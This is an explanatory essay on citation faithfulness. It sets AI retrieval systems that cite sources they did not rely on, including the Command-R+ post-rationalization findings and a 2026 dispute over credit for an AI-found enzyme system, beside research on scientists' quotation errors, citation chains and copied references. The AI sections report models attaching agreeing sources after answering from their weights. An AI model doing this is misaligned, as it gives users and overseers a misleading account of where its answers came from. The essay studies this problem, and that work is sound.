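# Checking whether the sources an AI names are the ones it relied on

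## Whether a source supports a claim and whether it was used

AI systems often name sources for their written answers. A chatbot may link to a medical journal when a patient asks about a drug, and an office assistant may cite a contract or a colleague's email. A model's stated source is whatever it names as the origin of something it wrote, whether a document, a person, a tool or a body of knowledge.

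When an AI names a source for a statement, it claims that the source backs the statement (support) and that the source played a part in producing the statement (reliance). People make the same two claims when they cite. Research on scientists' citations has mostly studied support, by counting quotation errors, where the cited work does not contain what the citing author attributes to it.

### Weights, context and retrieval

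The AIs discussed here are large language models, which write by predicting text one small piece at a time. A model can get information from its weights or its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and Cohere's Command-R+ has 104 billion of them. They hold what the model learned from its training text, but they don't label each fact with the document it came from. The context is the text the model receives along with a question, including instructions, earlier conversation and any documents. An overseer can read all of the context but can't read the weights in the same way.

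In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context before the model writes its answer. Developers use the method partly to curb invented answers and partly to give readers something to check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues built a typical system of this kind for *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). Their software cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), fetched 30 passages for each question, re-ranked them and passed the best five to the model Command-R+. A model given five passages about Germany still has everything it learned about Germany in training, and a sentence in its answer does not show whether the information came from the passages or from training.

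Citations can get into an AI's answer in three ways. The model can write them as it answers, because it was instructed to. It can also answer first and add them on a second pass. Command-R+, for example, predicts which passages are relevant and which of those it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. Or a separate search program can take the finished answer and look for pages that agree with it.

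Wallat and colleagues regard citations from such an after-the-fact search as unfaithful by design, because the model answers before the search for sources begins. In one version, the model has seen no documents, so no page can have contributed to the answer. In another, the model has read one set of documents and the program then runs a new search, so a citation may name a page the model used, but only by chance. They group the Command-R+ procedure with citing while answering, which may produce citations that reflect what the model used but doesn't guarantee it.

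### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a page with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. Wallat and colleagues use this example to distinguish two ways the model could have produced that output. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have answered from its weights, as it would have without the page, and then cited a page that contained the same answer. In both cases, a reader who follows the citation finds a sentence that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and one of their experiments suggests that it is common in Command-R+.

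Their definition of a faithful citation starts from the set of documents that the system retrieved, a statement in the answer, and the claim that the statement expresses. Citing a document for the statement is faithful if

1. the document belongs to the retrieved set,
2. the document supports the claim, and
3. the document causally affected the claim.

Under this definition, a source must support the claim, not just the words that carry the citation mark. In one of their examples, the mark is on the word "tallest", but the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A page about skyscrapers may contain that word without supporting the claim. A source can also support a false claim. If an old page gives Bonn as Germany's capital, a model that repeats this and cites the page has cited it properly, even though the answer is wrong.

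The definition applies only to retrieval systems because it requires the system to have retrieved the document. A model that names Darwin with no document in its context cannot give a faithful citation in this sense, even if the claim came from a passage of Darwin's in its training text. Wallat and colleagues would prefer that such a model leave the citation out or give "model memory" as its source. Reliance requires only the causal condition, so a model can rely on a person, a tool or a training text as well as a retrieved page.

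Since a source can support a claim without having produced it, and the other way round, there are four combinations. The Berlin question is enough to illustrate all of them:

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relied on the page** | The model takes "Berlin" from a page that gives Berlin as the capital, and cites that page. | The model uses a page stating that Bonn is no longer the capital to settle on Berlin, and cites the Bonn page. |
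| **The model did not rely on the page** | The model answers "Berlin" from its weights and cites a page that happens to agree. | The model answers "Berlin" from its weights and cites a page about Berlin's night-life, because the word occurs there. |

Reading the cited page shows whether it supports the claim (the table's columns), but not whether the model used it (the rows). This is most troublesome in the left column, where both citations look perfect. The Bonn page fails Wallat and colleagues' definition because it doesn't support the claim, and a fact-checker would rightly reject it, yet it accurately indicates how the model arrived at its answer. Someone investigating why a model made a mistake might find that citation more useful than a well-supported one that had nothing to do with the answer.

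### Dependence and internal use

"Causally affected" covers both dependence and internal use, which usually occur together. An answer depends on a source if the answer would have been different without it. The model uses a source internally if information from the source passed through the model's computation into the answer, even if the answer would have been the same without it.

A model can use a page internally even if its answer does not depend on that page. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and copies "Berlin" from the page. If the page were removed and the question asked again, the model would still answer "Berlin" from its weights. Philosophers of causation call this pattern preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced.

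Wallat and colleagues say that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, either the statement or the process that produced it should change. For instance, the model might use another document or its memory instead. They left this test to later work because detecting a change in process that doesn't affect the output requires examining the model's internals.

An answer can also depend on a passage that the model didn't use internally. In their trials, adding an unrelated passage with a few planted words to the context sometimes changed the answer. Such an answer depends on the passage in the minimal sense that it would have been different without it, even if the passage's subject matter contributed nothing.

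The purpose of the check determines whether dependence or internal use matters. When a journal retracts a paper, a hospital may want to know which of a model's recommendations would be different without it, which is a question of dependence. A law firm that wants to know whether one client's confidential file fed into advice for another is asking about internal use, and it is no defence that the model could have given the same advice without the file.

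### Checking a claim and counting the evidence

If a cited source supports a claim, an overseer can use it to check the claim. Whether the model relied on that source affects how much weight to give the model's agreement with other opinions. Suppose a manager gives a model a consultant's memo, which concludes that a supplier is solvent, and asks the model for its own view. The model answers that the supplier is solvent and cites the supplier's accounts. If the accounts support this, the manager can use them to verify the claim. But if the model took its answer from the memo and then looked for something to cite, it has only repeated the consultant's opinion, and the manager doesn't have a second one.

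A search for pages that agree also tends to miss pages that don't, so a reader can learn little about the rest of the file from a well-supported citation found this way. Wallat and colleagues make the related argument that unfaithful citations can be factually correct, are therefore hard to spot, and encourage misplaced trust. They do not extend this argument to counting independent pieces of evidence, which is an inference from their definition.

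### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In the autumn of 2026, biologists quarrelled mainly over whether a source had been used, and much less over whether it supported a claim. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial sequence that became the basis of gene editing. Nobody yet knew what the system did.

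Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reported from Anthropic's preprint that the company's team gave Claude a single research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions of AI agents, and produced 19 reports for people to review. An agent found the system while following a side path. It was examining the sequence next to one odd enzyme when it noted that a run of repeats was visible "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with systems that biologists had already described and searched the published literature before filing its report. On this account, the source of the finding is the DNA itself.

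Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, gives a different account. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, Martínez Ron (2026) reported that Mestre said he had described the system in 2022. According to that article's headline, Mestre suspects that the AI stole his ideas.

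Mestre was more careful with CNN a week later, judging by the summary in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he could not demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on considerably more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

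*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Anthropic denies it learned from Mestre's conversations. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

Support is easy to check here. A biologist can look for the repeats in the DNA, and Mestre in effect agrees that they exist by claiming the same finding. His drafts might show who saw the repeats first, but they would not show whether one party relied on the other, because two parties who study the same viral DNA can find the same repeats independently.

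The finding could have relied on Mestre's work only if that work reached the agents. It could have reached them through the weights, if training included his chats, or through the context, if someone who knew his results helped write the brief. Anthropic's reported denial covers Mestre's conversations with Claude, but not his milder suspicion about prior knowledge and expert guidance. Recul notes that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

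Even proof that the chats had entered Claude's training would not show that the agents relied on them. An agent that counts repeats in raw DNA behaves as an independent discoverer would, but a model might behave the same way if its weights had inclined it to look in that spot. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the agents would have filed that report if Mestre had never typed his analyses into Claude, because Anthropic holds the training records and Mestre's evidence is in drafts that he has not published. If the agents would not have filed it, the announcement omits a source that the finding depended on.

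## How often scientists misstate the work they cite

In 1985 de Lacey, Record and Wade looked up 300 references from medical journals and found that the citing authors had misrepresented 15% of them. Dozens of teams have since repeated the exercise, mostly in medicine. They check whether a source supports what is attributed to it. In these studies, a quotation is any passage that attributes something to a source, with or without quotation marks, and a reference is an entry in the list at the end of the article. Several quotations can cite the same reference, which affects the error rate considerably.

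### How a quotation-error study works

Researchers who measure how often scientists misstate the work they cite rarely choose journals at random. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, compared the methods of earlier studies and found 15 meant to represent medicine or one of its specialties. In 14 of them, the researchers had picked the journals themselves. Two teams, for example, sampled orthopaedic journals, one from 2007–8 and the other from 2009. By Mogull's recalculation, one team found errors in 34.2% of quotations and the other in 17.9%. Yet the teams got similar results for the two journals they both covered (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other). The difference between the studies probably came from the journals that only one team had included.

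Next, the team samples references from the papers' lists, usually at random, and looks for the passages that cite each one. A paper may cite a reference several times, and in one dermatology article, 13 passages cited the same reference. Some teams grade every passage, while others keep one result per reference but differ on which one. Of ten teams in Mogull's review that kept one result, four kept the worst error, one kept the mildest, one graded only the first passage, and four did not explain their choice.

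Checking a citation requires reading the source, but some references are so garbled that nobody can find it. Jergas and Baethge (2015) excluded these references from the error rates in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*.

Finally, raters, usually specialists in the field, compare each passage with its source and grade the match. In the better studies, two raters grade separately and then resolve disagreements by discussion, but only 15 of the 28 studies that Jergas and Baethge reviewed had a second independent rater.

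How often the raters agree shows how far a grade depends on who gives it. A plain percentage flatters them, because most quotations are sound and two people who handed out grades blindly would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of quotations on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

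Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each rater marks 17% of quotations as wrong. They would agree on 71.8% of the quotations by chance (0.17² + 0.83²). If they agree on 92.4%, kappa is (0.924 − 0.718)/(1 − 0.718), or 0.73.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), the largest review of these studies, found the same kappa on average. By the usual conventions it counts as good agreement, but only seven of the 46 studies reported a kappa. Raters also agree less about small errors than large ones. One team covered by the 2015 review calculated kappa separately for minor errors and got 0.26.

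### What counts as an error

Most teams divide errors into major and minor. An error is major if the source gives the claim no support, and Mogull collected real examples. Sometimes the source doesn't address the point. Anatomists described the usual shapes of a heart muscle "according to Victor's classification" for the left ventricle, but the paper by Victor and Nayak contains no such classification and concerns the right ventricle. Sometimes the source is about something else. One team cited an article by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but Lowe wrote about treatment and did not discuss causes. And sometimes the source contradicts the claim. Public-health researchers wrote that their subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but they cited a study of lead-poisoned rats whose kidneys kept failing after the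 lead in their blood had fallen to normal.

A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact. It may be an overgeneralization, as when authors wrote that a study had found no link between serum retinol (vitamin A in the blood) and cancer, although the study covered only breast cancer. It may also be a wrong detail, as in a case from the 1985 study where the citing authors wrote "42 patients" but the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Whether an error is minor is a matter of judgement, because the retinol sentence could badly mislead a reader interested in lung cancer.

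A secondary quotation cites a work for a claim that the work only reports from another source. Typically, an author cites a review article instead of the original study. Many researchers count this as an error because readers will not find the data in the cited work, the credit goes to the wrong people, and secondary quotations are often inaccurate. But the review may well contain the claim, and it may be what the author read. Baethge and Jergas include secondary quotations in their total, while Mogull counts them separately.

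### One quotation in six

Baethge and Jergas looked for every study of quotation errors in medicine, in any language. They found 46, published between 1985 and 2024 and covering 32,074 quotations. From the pooled results, they estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval: 14.1% to 20.0%). They put major errors (quotations with no support in their source) at 8.0%, minor errors at 7.8% and secondary quotations at 5.3%. These three figures do not add up to the total because not every team reported every category.

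Results vary widely between studies. The confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, which is the range where a new study's result might plausibly fall, runs from 5% to 46%, so a rate of 8% or 35% in another set of journals would not be unusual. Baethge and Jergas themselves advise against relying on the exact figure.

They found no improvement over time in quotations dating from 1984 to 2022. The estimated trend is almost flat, but slow change is possible. At the two ends of their uncertainty interval, the error rate would either fall from 16.9% to about 13% in ten years or rise to about 20%. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other authors cite their articles, had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

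It is less clear how much harm the errors do. Baethge rated the wrong quotations in an earlier study of psychiatric papers as highly important to the citing paper's message in 21% of cases, of intermediate importance in 74% and negligible in 5%. None of the 46 teams reported how often authors omit a source they should have cited, and raters have no reference to look up when a citation is missing.

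Nearly all these quotations date from before scientists could write with chatbots, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* covers a newer problem, references to works that do not exist. Hosseini, who was interviewed for the article, considers inaccurate AI-generated citations to real works the "bigger and more important problem".

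### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. Their estimate fell over the following decade mainly because they changed the denominator, not because scientists became more careful.

Most teams had divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. A team that found 20 wrong quotations in a sample of 100 references would report an error rate of 20%. But authors often cite the same work more than once, so one reference can contribute several errors, and the 20% is not really a percentage. In the four studies that counted both quotations and references, Mogull found 1,470 quotations for 888 references, or 1.66 each. At that ratio, the 100 references would have 166 quotations, and 20 errors would be 12% of them. A reader who wants to know the chance that a particular passage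 is wrong needs the 12%.

Mogull recalculated the 15 representative studies in this way. Their 804 errors come to 24.1 per 100 references, but 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%). Mogull excluded secondary quotations from that figure where the data allowed. In the seven studies that reported them, secondary quotations made up another 10.4%.

Baethge and Jergas used the same correction in 2025, with a ratio of 1.56 quotations per reference. Applying it to the 28 studies from their earlier review lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly the new total.

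The correction may be too strong. Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations for 22 of their 46 studies, and the pooled error rate in those was 12.7%, against 21.5% in the other 24, which they take as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative. Multiplying the 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the correction gives about 20%, so the correction itself could account for most of the difference between the two groups. It may be too strong partly because a team that keeps only one error per reference misses any others, so dividing its count by all the quotations makes the rate too low. Keeping the worst error per reference exaggerates only the share of errors that are major, though Mogull worries that it pushed the estimate up. If the correction is too strong, the true rate in medicine is probably nearer 20% than 17%.

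### How strict the grader is

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found 25% of them wrong. The citations came in equal numbers from Nature, Nature Communications, Science, Science Advances and PNAS (the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences), according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020). In a sample this small, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way, so the rate may not be much higher than in medicine.

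They also used a different scale, which *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as having four grades: fully substantiated, partially substantiated, unsubstantiated (the source contradicts the claim) and impossible to substantiate (a reader cannot verify the claim from the cited paper). On this scale, a quotation that is mostly right can still count as an error. The paper also reports a much larger study in psychology, in which Cobb and colleagues classed 81.2% of 3,347 citations from eight prominent journals as accurate.

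For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) surveyed researchers, sending each a real passage that cited their own work and asking them to judge it. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% did not consider the citation appropriate, very close to the medical average. The rate did not differ significantly between disciplines.

The same researchers also rated how well their article supported the statement. Only 1.6% said it contradicted the statement and 6.5% said it was unrelated, for a total of 8.1%, about the rate of major errors in medicine. Another 29.5% said their article supported the statement only partially, so a grader who required full support would find an error rate of 37.6% in the same passages. But among the researchers who thought the passage oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate.

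The survey's weak point is its low response rate. Wakeling and colleagues sent 127,928 invitations and heard back from about 2%. They attribute much of this to spam filters, but researchers with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer.

### How errors spread along citation chains

An error rate counts each quotation separately, so it doesn't show how a misstatement in one paper can pass into many later ones as authors take claims from one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a single claim through an entire literature. Many researchers believed that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the 242 papers that discussed this claim and the 675 citations between them, and marked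 each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

Four papers from one laboratory had original data supporting the claim, and they became the main authorities for it. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted it. In three of these six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, though a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet of the 214 citations to original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so scientists seem to have neglected the critical papers because of their results, not because of who wrote them.

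A quotation check would not catch selective citation, because an author who cites only the four supportive papers may describe each of them accurately. Baethge and Jergas also leave selective citation out of their error rates.

Greenberg also found errors that raters would catch. One team had found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few fibres containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations. The number is large because chains multiply. If four papers cite a review, and four more cite each of those, there are already 16 routes back to the review. The total counts these routes, and far fewer papers or readers may have been involved.

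Authors also repeated a guess as fact. An early paper suggested that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Later authors cited that paper when stating, without the "may", that the deposits come before other damage. They gave 37 citations for this claim about timing, and nine of those were to papers that did not address it.

The claim spread mainly through review articles, which contain no new data. Four reviews from the same research group lie on 95% of the citation chains. No review mentioned the critical results, so an author who learned the subject from reviews would not have come across them. This is a stronger objection to secondary quotation than that it credits the wrong people.

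Greenberg studied only one claim, did most of the classification alone and did not test whether the claim was true. However, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies the method to another subject and reports a similar pattern. It describes 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The surgeons who wrote them cited one another heavily but only twice cited an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness.

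Such cases may not be typical, because researchers tend to investigate a claim or a paper after noticing that others cite it wrongly. Baethge and Jergas exclude studies of a single cited paper for this reason. Wakeling and colleagues mention an extreme example, in which Stang and colleagues examined citations of a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of medical studies. In 98% of the indirect quotations, authors presented the commentary as support for using the scale, when it argued against using it.

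*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) gives broader evidence that claims drift as authors pass them on. The researchers built a program that scores how closely a citing sentence matches the original claim, and ran it on 13 million pairs of sentences. When one paper restates a claim loosely, later papers that cite both it and the original tend to restate the original even more loosely. The researchers call this the "telephone effect". Science Surf's *Citation quality* notes that the study could not pick out citations that were clearly wrong, so the study measures drift more than error.

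*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* includes one example in which evidence on opioid addiction came from a specific hospital setting, but later authors often left out that restriction. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, a 1980 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine on addiction in patients treated with narcotics. They cite an analysis suggesting that inaccurate citations of the letter may have contributed to the opioid epidemic in the United States.

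### Why an automated checker found twice as many errors

Checking quotations by hand is slow, and most teams check fewer than 400. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used a language model instead. For each citing sentence, their program finds the 50 most relevant sentences in the cited paper, narrows them to five and uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to assess whether the citation is accurate. They ran it on 2,898 citations to the 100 most cited papers in a large open-access collection of biomedical articles. The program classified 981 of them, or 34%, as wrong, which is twice the rate that Baethge and Jergas found.

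Some of this difference could come from the checker's own mistakes. On citations that people had already graded, it was right 69% of the time and caught 113 of 220 errors. If those citations contained the same share of errors as the full set they came from, the checker must also have flagged about a fifth of the accurate ones. At those rates, if 16.9% of quotations were wrong, it would flag about 25%, which accounts for about half of the gap between 16.9% and 34%. Two out of three of those flags would be false alarms.

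The human graders, however, had found even more errors than the program. For the 2024 study, five life sciences students graded 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers and marked 39.2% as wrong. If that share is right, a checker with the same faults would flag about 32% of citations, close to the 34% that the program flagged. The main question is therefore why the students found so many errors.

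How often scientists misstate the work they cite depends partly on what counts as an error. Sarol and colleagues added a category for citations that leave it unclear what the author is attributing to the source, often because the reference is one of several in the same bracket. This category accounts for about a third of the errors.

| Errors counted | Share of the 3,063 citations |
|---|---|
| All categories | 39.2% |
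| Without unclear citations | 25.6% |
| Without unclear citations and secondary quotations | 22.9% |
| Major errors only | 18.0% |

The rate of major errors alone is more than twice the 8.0% in Baethge and Jergas's review, which a broader definition of minor errors cannot explain. The students may have been harsher or less expert than the usual raters. They were not specialists in each paper's subject, and their agreement on the accuracy grades was low for this kind of study (average kappa 0.31).

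The choice of famous papers seems a less likely explanation. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study in which Pavlovic and colleagues checked 7,438 citations to 27 highly cited biomedical articles and found only 9.2% of the citations wrong. When the raters suspected an error, they consulted the first author of the cited article. Those authors may have accepted many citations that a student would have marked wrong.

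Most of the gap between 16.9% and 34% therefore seems to come from what the graders counted as an error and how they judged doubtful cases. The checker's misses and false alarms largely cancel out in the total, but they make its result for any single citation unreliable. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu ran their tests between November 2024 and January 2025, and newer models may well do better. Huang and colleagues have since improved detection by training a model further on graded examples (fine-tuning). But researchers still have to test such a checker against human grades, and where two graders often disagree about the same citation, researchers cannot tell whether the checker or the grader is wrong.

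## How often scientists' citations reflect what influenced them

Quotation-error rates measure how often scientists misstate the works they cite, not how often those works influenced them. Sociologists of science have long disagreed about how often to expect such influence.

### Debts and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton regarded a citation as the repayment of an intellectual debt, which would make a reference list roughly a record of what influenced the author. Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977, and Bruno Latour in later books, that scientists cite to persuade. Citing an established expert lends a claim more weight than citing an unknown, whether or not the expert's work shaped the claim. Nicolaisen's review *Citation Analysis* (2007) discusses these views as the normative and social constructivist theories of citing.

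The theories differ most clearly over works that an author finds after deciding what to say. If such a work did not influence the author, there is no intellectual debt to acknowledge, but the author may still find it useful for convincing a reviewer.

### Asking the authors

In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked scientists about their own citations. Many other studies of why scientists cite have relied on outsiders, who read the citing passage and infer its purpose. In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015, covering 15 fields from oncology to linguistics. About 15% (9,380) completed the survey, rating 17,154 of their own references, at most two each, by how much each had affected their research choices.

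| Answer | Explanation given to the authors |
|---|---|
| 5. Very major | "motivated the entire project" |
| 4. Major | "influenced a core part of paper, e.g. choice of theory or method" |
| 3. Moderate | "influenced an important part of the paper, e.g. additional analysis" |
| 2. Minor | "influenced a small part of paper, e.g. added sentence(s) to Discussion" |
| 1. Very minor | "paper would've been very similar without this reference" |

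Excluding references to their own work, authors rated 54% of the references as minor or very minor influences and 17.6% as major or very major.

The authors may still have used references in the 54%. If a reference led an author to add a sentence to the discussion, that sentence depended on it, even though the rest of the paper did not. Only the lowest answer, "very minor", describes a reference that made almost no difference. It must account for less than half of the 54%, or under 27% of all references, because "minor" was the most common answer. This matters for any comparison with AI, because Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation for one statement at a time, while Teplitskiy and colleagues asked about whole papers.

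The sample also biases the 54% in both directions. The researchers chose many of the references so that rarely cited papers appeared as often as highly cited ones. Authors rated rarely cited papers as slightly less influential, so the figure may be a little too high for an ordinary reference list. But authors could skip references they didn't remember, which probably had little influence, so the figure may also be too low.

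Teplitskiy and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the claims, but many of the references must have. In medicine, about a quarter of references are misquoted. If the same were true here, and all the misquoted references were among the 54% that had little influence, more than a quarter of all references would still be accurate but have had little influence on the paper. So most references can support the claims they are cited for even if most had little influence.

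The survey is evidence against one version of the persuasion theory, in which authors cite famous papers mainly to drop names. The researchers estimated that a reference to a paper with one citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence, compared with 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Still, about four in five references to papers with 10,000 citations were not major influences.

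### How far to trust the authors' answers

In *Status drives how we cite*, an earlier preprint on the same survey, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) call the respondents' answers "ground truth". But the respondents were recalling papers they had published about three years before, and people can be wrong about what influenced their decisions. The 2022 paper acknowledges this problem and reports a check for one kind of bias.

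Authors might exaggerate the influence of prestigious works and play down that of obscure ones, so the researchers showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited the reference and how it ranked in its field. If authors wanted to seem influenced by prestigious works, this information should have changed their answers. According to the paper's *Supplementary information*, it made almost no difference. For references in the less-cited half of their field, the average influence rating changed by −0.006 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.056. The information did lower respondents' ratings of the same papers' quality by about three percentile points, so they had not simply ignored it.

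This is good evidence against a large prestige bias, but it doesn't test for other biases. An author who wanted every reference to look well chosen would have overrated them all, whether or not the screen showed a citation count. If authors did this, the true share of references with little influence is higher than 54%. The experiment also couldn't detect faulty memory.

Reading the papers more closely would not settle which works influenced them. For *MUSES* (2026), researchers collected authors' reports of which works had shaped their papers, then used a classifier to find passages in which authors wrote that they had built on a cited work's ideas, methods or framing. The classifier found such a passage in only 7.6% of the 1,640 cases where an author had named a work as an influence and the citing text was usable. The rate for other works cited in the same papers was 1.8%, so the wording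 gives some indication of influence. Reviewers also read the available passages for 40 of the works the classifier had not flagged and found no such description, which suggests that it wasn't missing many. Either authors rarely write down how a work influenced them, or they overstate its influence when asked.

### References found late in a project

Teplitskiy and colleagues also asked when authors first came across each reference. The 2020 preprint divides a project into five stages: before it starts, early work such as design and data collection, the middle (for example, analysis), drafting, and peer review. Authors had found 58.2% of the references in the first two stages. References found during drafting scored about one point lower for influence on the five-point scale than those found before the project began. Authors also knew the contents of these later references less well, and had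 more often found them by searching a database than through colleagues or talks.

Part of that decline is unavoidable, since a paper found during drafting can't have motivated the project. But the decline also fits the researchers' suggestion that scientists first look for ideas to pursue, and later for references to justify what they have already done.

Late citing resembles post-rationalization in a language model, where the model answers from its weights and then attaches a document that agrees. Teplitskiy and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is imperfect. A scientist who looks for support while drafting may find a contradictory result and change the claim. The claim also usually rests on the scientist's own data, and readers understand that many references only relate it to other work. A user who asks a chatbot a factual question has no such data to examine and will probably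 assume the answer came from the cited page.

Knowing when a source was found is also less informative for a model than for a scientist. If a scientist found a paper after writing a claim, the claim can't have come from that paper. But a model may have a page in its context from the start and still answer from its weights.

### Influences missing from the reference list

Authors also leave out works that they used. In *Problems of Citation Analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) examined articles in biogeography, the study of where species live. They found that most of what had influenced the articles went uncited, and that authors made extensive use of work that is seldom or never cited. They studied only one field, so their result may not hold for science in general. In *MUSES*, authors likewise named some influential works that were missing from their own bibliographies.

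Meng, Varol and Barabási searched for omissions on a much larger scale in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023). They define a hidden citation as a clear mention of a discovery without a reference to the paper that introduced it. For example, someone might write about "quantum discord" without citing the 2001 paper to which physicists trace the idea.

To find such cases, the researchers ran a topic model on the text around citations in physics papers. A topic model is a program that groups phrases and papers that tend to occur together. The model identified phrases that belong to a single topic with a probability above 95%, and the papers that authors typically cite for that topic. The researchers then counted the papers that used one of these phrases but cited none of the topic's founding papers. They also asked specialists to check a sample of topics, and the model had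 identified 90% of the founding papers that the specialists chose.

Meng and colleagues found hidden citations for 343 topics in physics. On average, a founding paper had 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. They call these figures for individual papers provisional, because their method works on topics and has to divide the credit among papers. They also found that the probability that a paper mentioning a topic will cite its founding paper falls by about 20% over 20 years.

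A hidden citation isn't always an omission by the author, though. A physicist who mentions inflation depends on the idea, but may have learned it from a textbook and never opened the 1981 paper. Citing that paper would then credit the right people but wrongly imply that the physicist had read it. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, about 60% of the papers with hidden citations cited another work that cited a founding paper.

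### Copied misprints

Typing errors in citations are evidence of what scientists relied on. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The volume, page number or year was wrong in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to mistype a reference in the same way, so most of those 78 citations must have been copied, directly or indirectly, from a single mistake.

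Simkin and Roychowdhury used the repetitions to estimate how many citers had consulted the original paper. Let T be the number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. Then T − D citations, or 151, repeat someone else's error, which is about 3.4 copies for each distinct misprint. A copier doesn't know which references contain errors, so correct references should spread at the same rate. Each reference taken from the original then accounts for itself and about 3.4 copies. If R is the share of citers who consulted the original,

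R ≈ 1 / (1 + 3.4) ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, set out this reasoning in full. Their complete model follows the citations as they accumulate. Each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper's list, then either consults the original, with probability R, or copies the reference. In both cases the citer may introduce a new misprint. With N as the total number of citations, the model gives

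R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22.

A further correction, for misprints that have not had time to spread fully, lowers this to 0.17.

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, repeated the analysis for twelve famous papers, since only heavily cited papers collect enough misprints to analyze. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. In their simulations, the share of citers who consulted the original ranges from 10% to 49% across the papers, although the data are consistent with a share of 20% for every paper.

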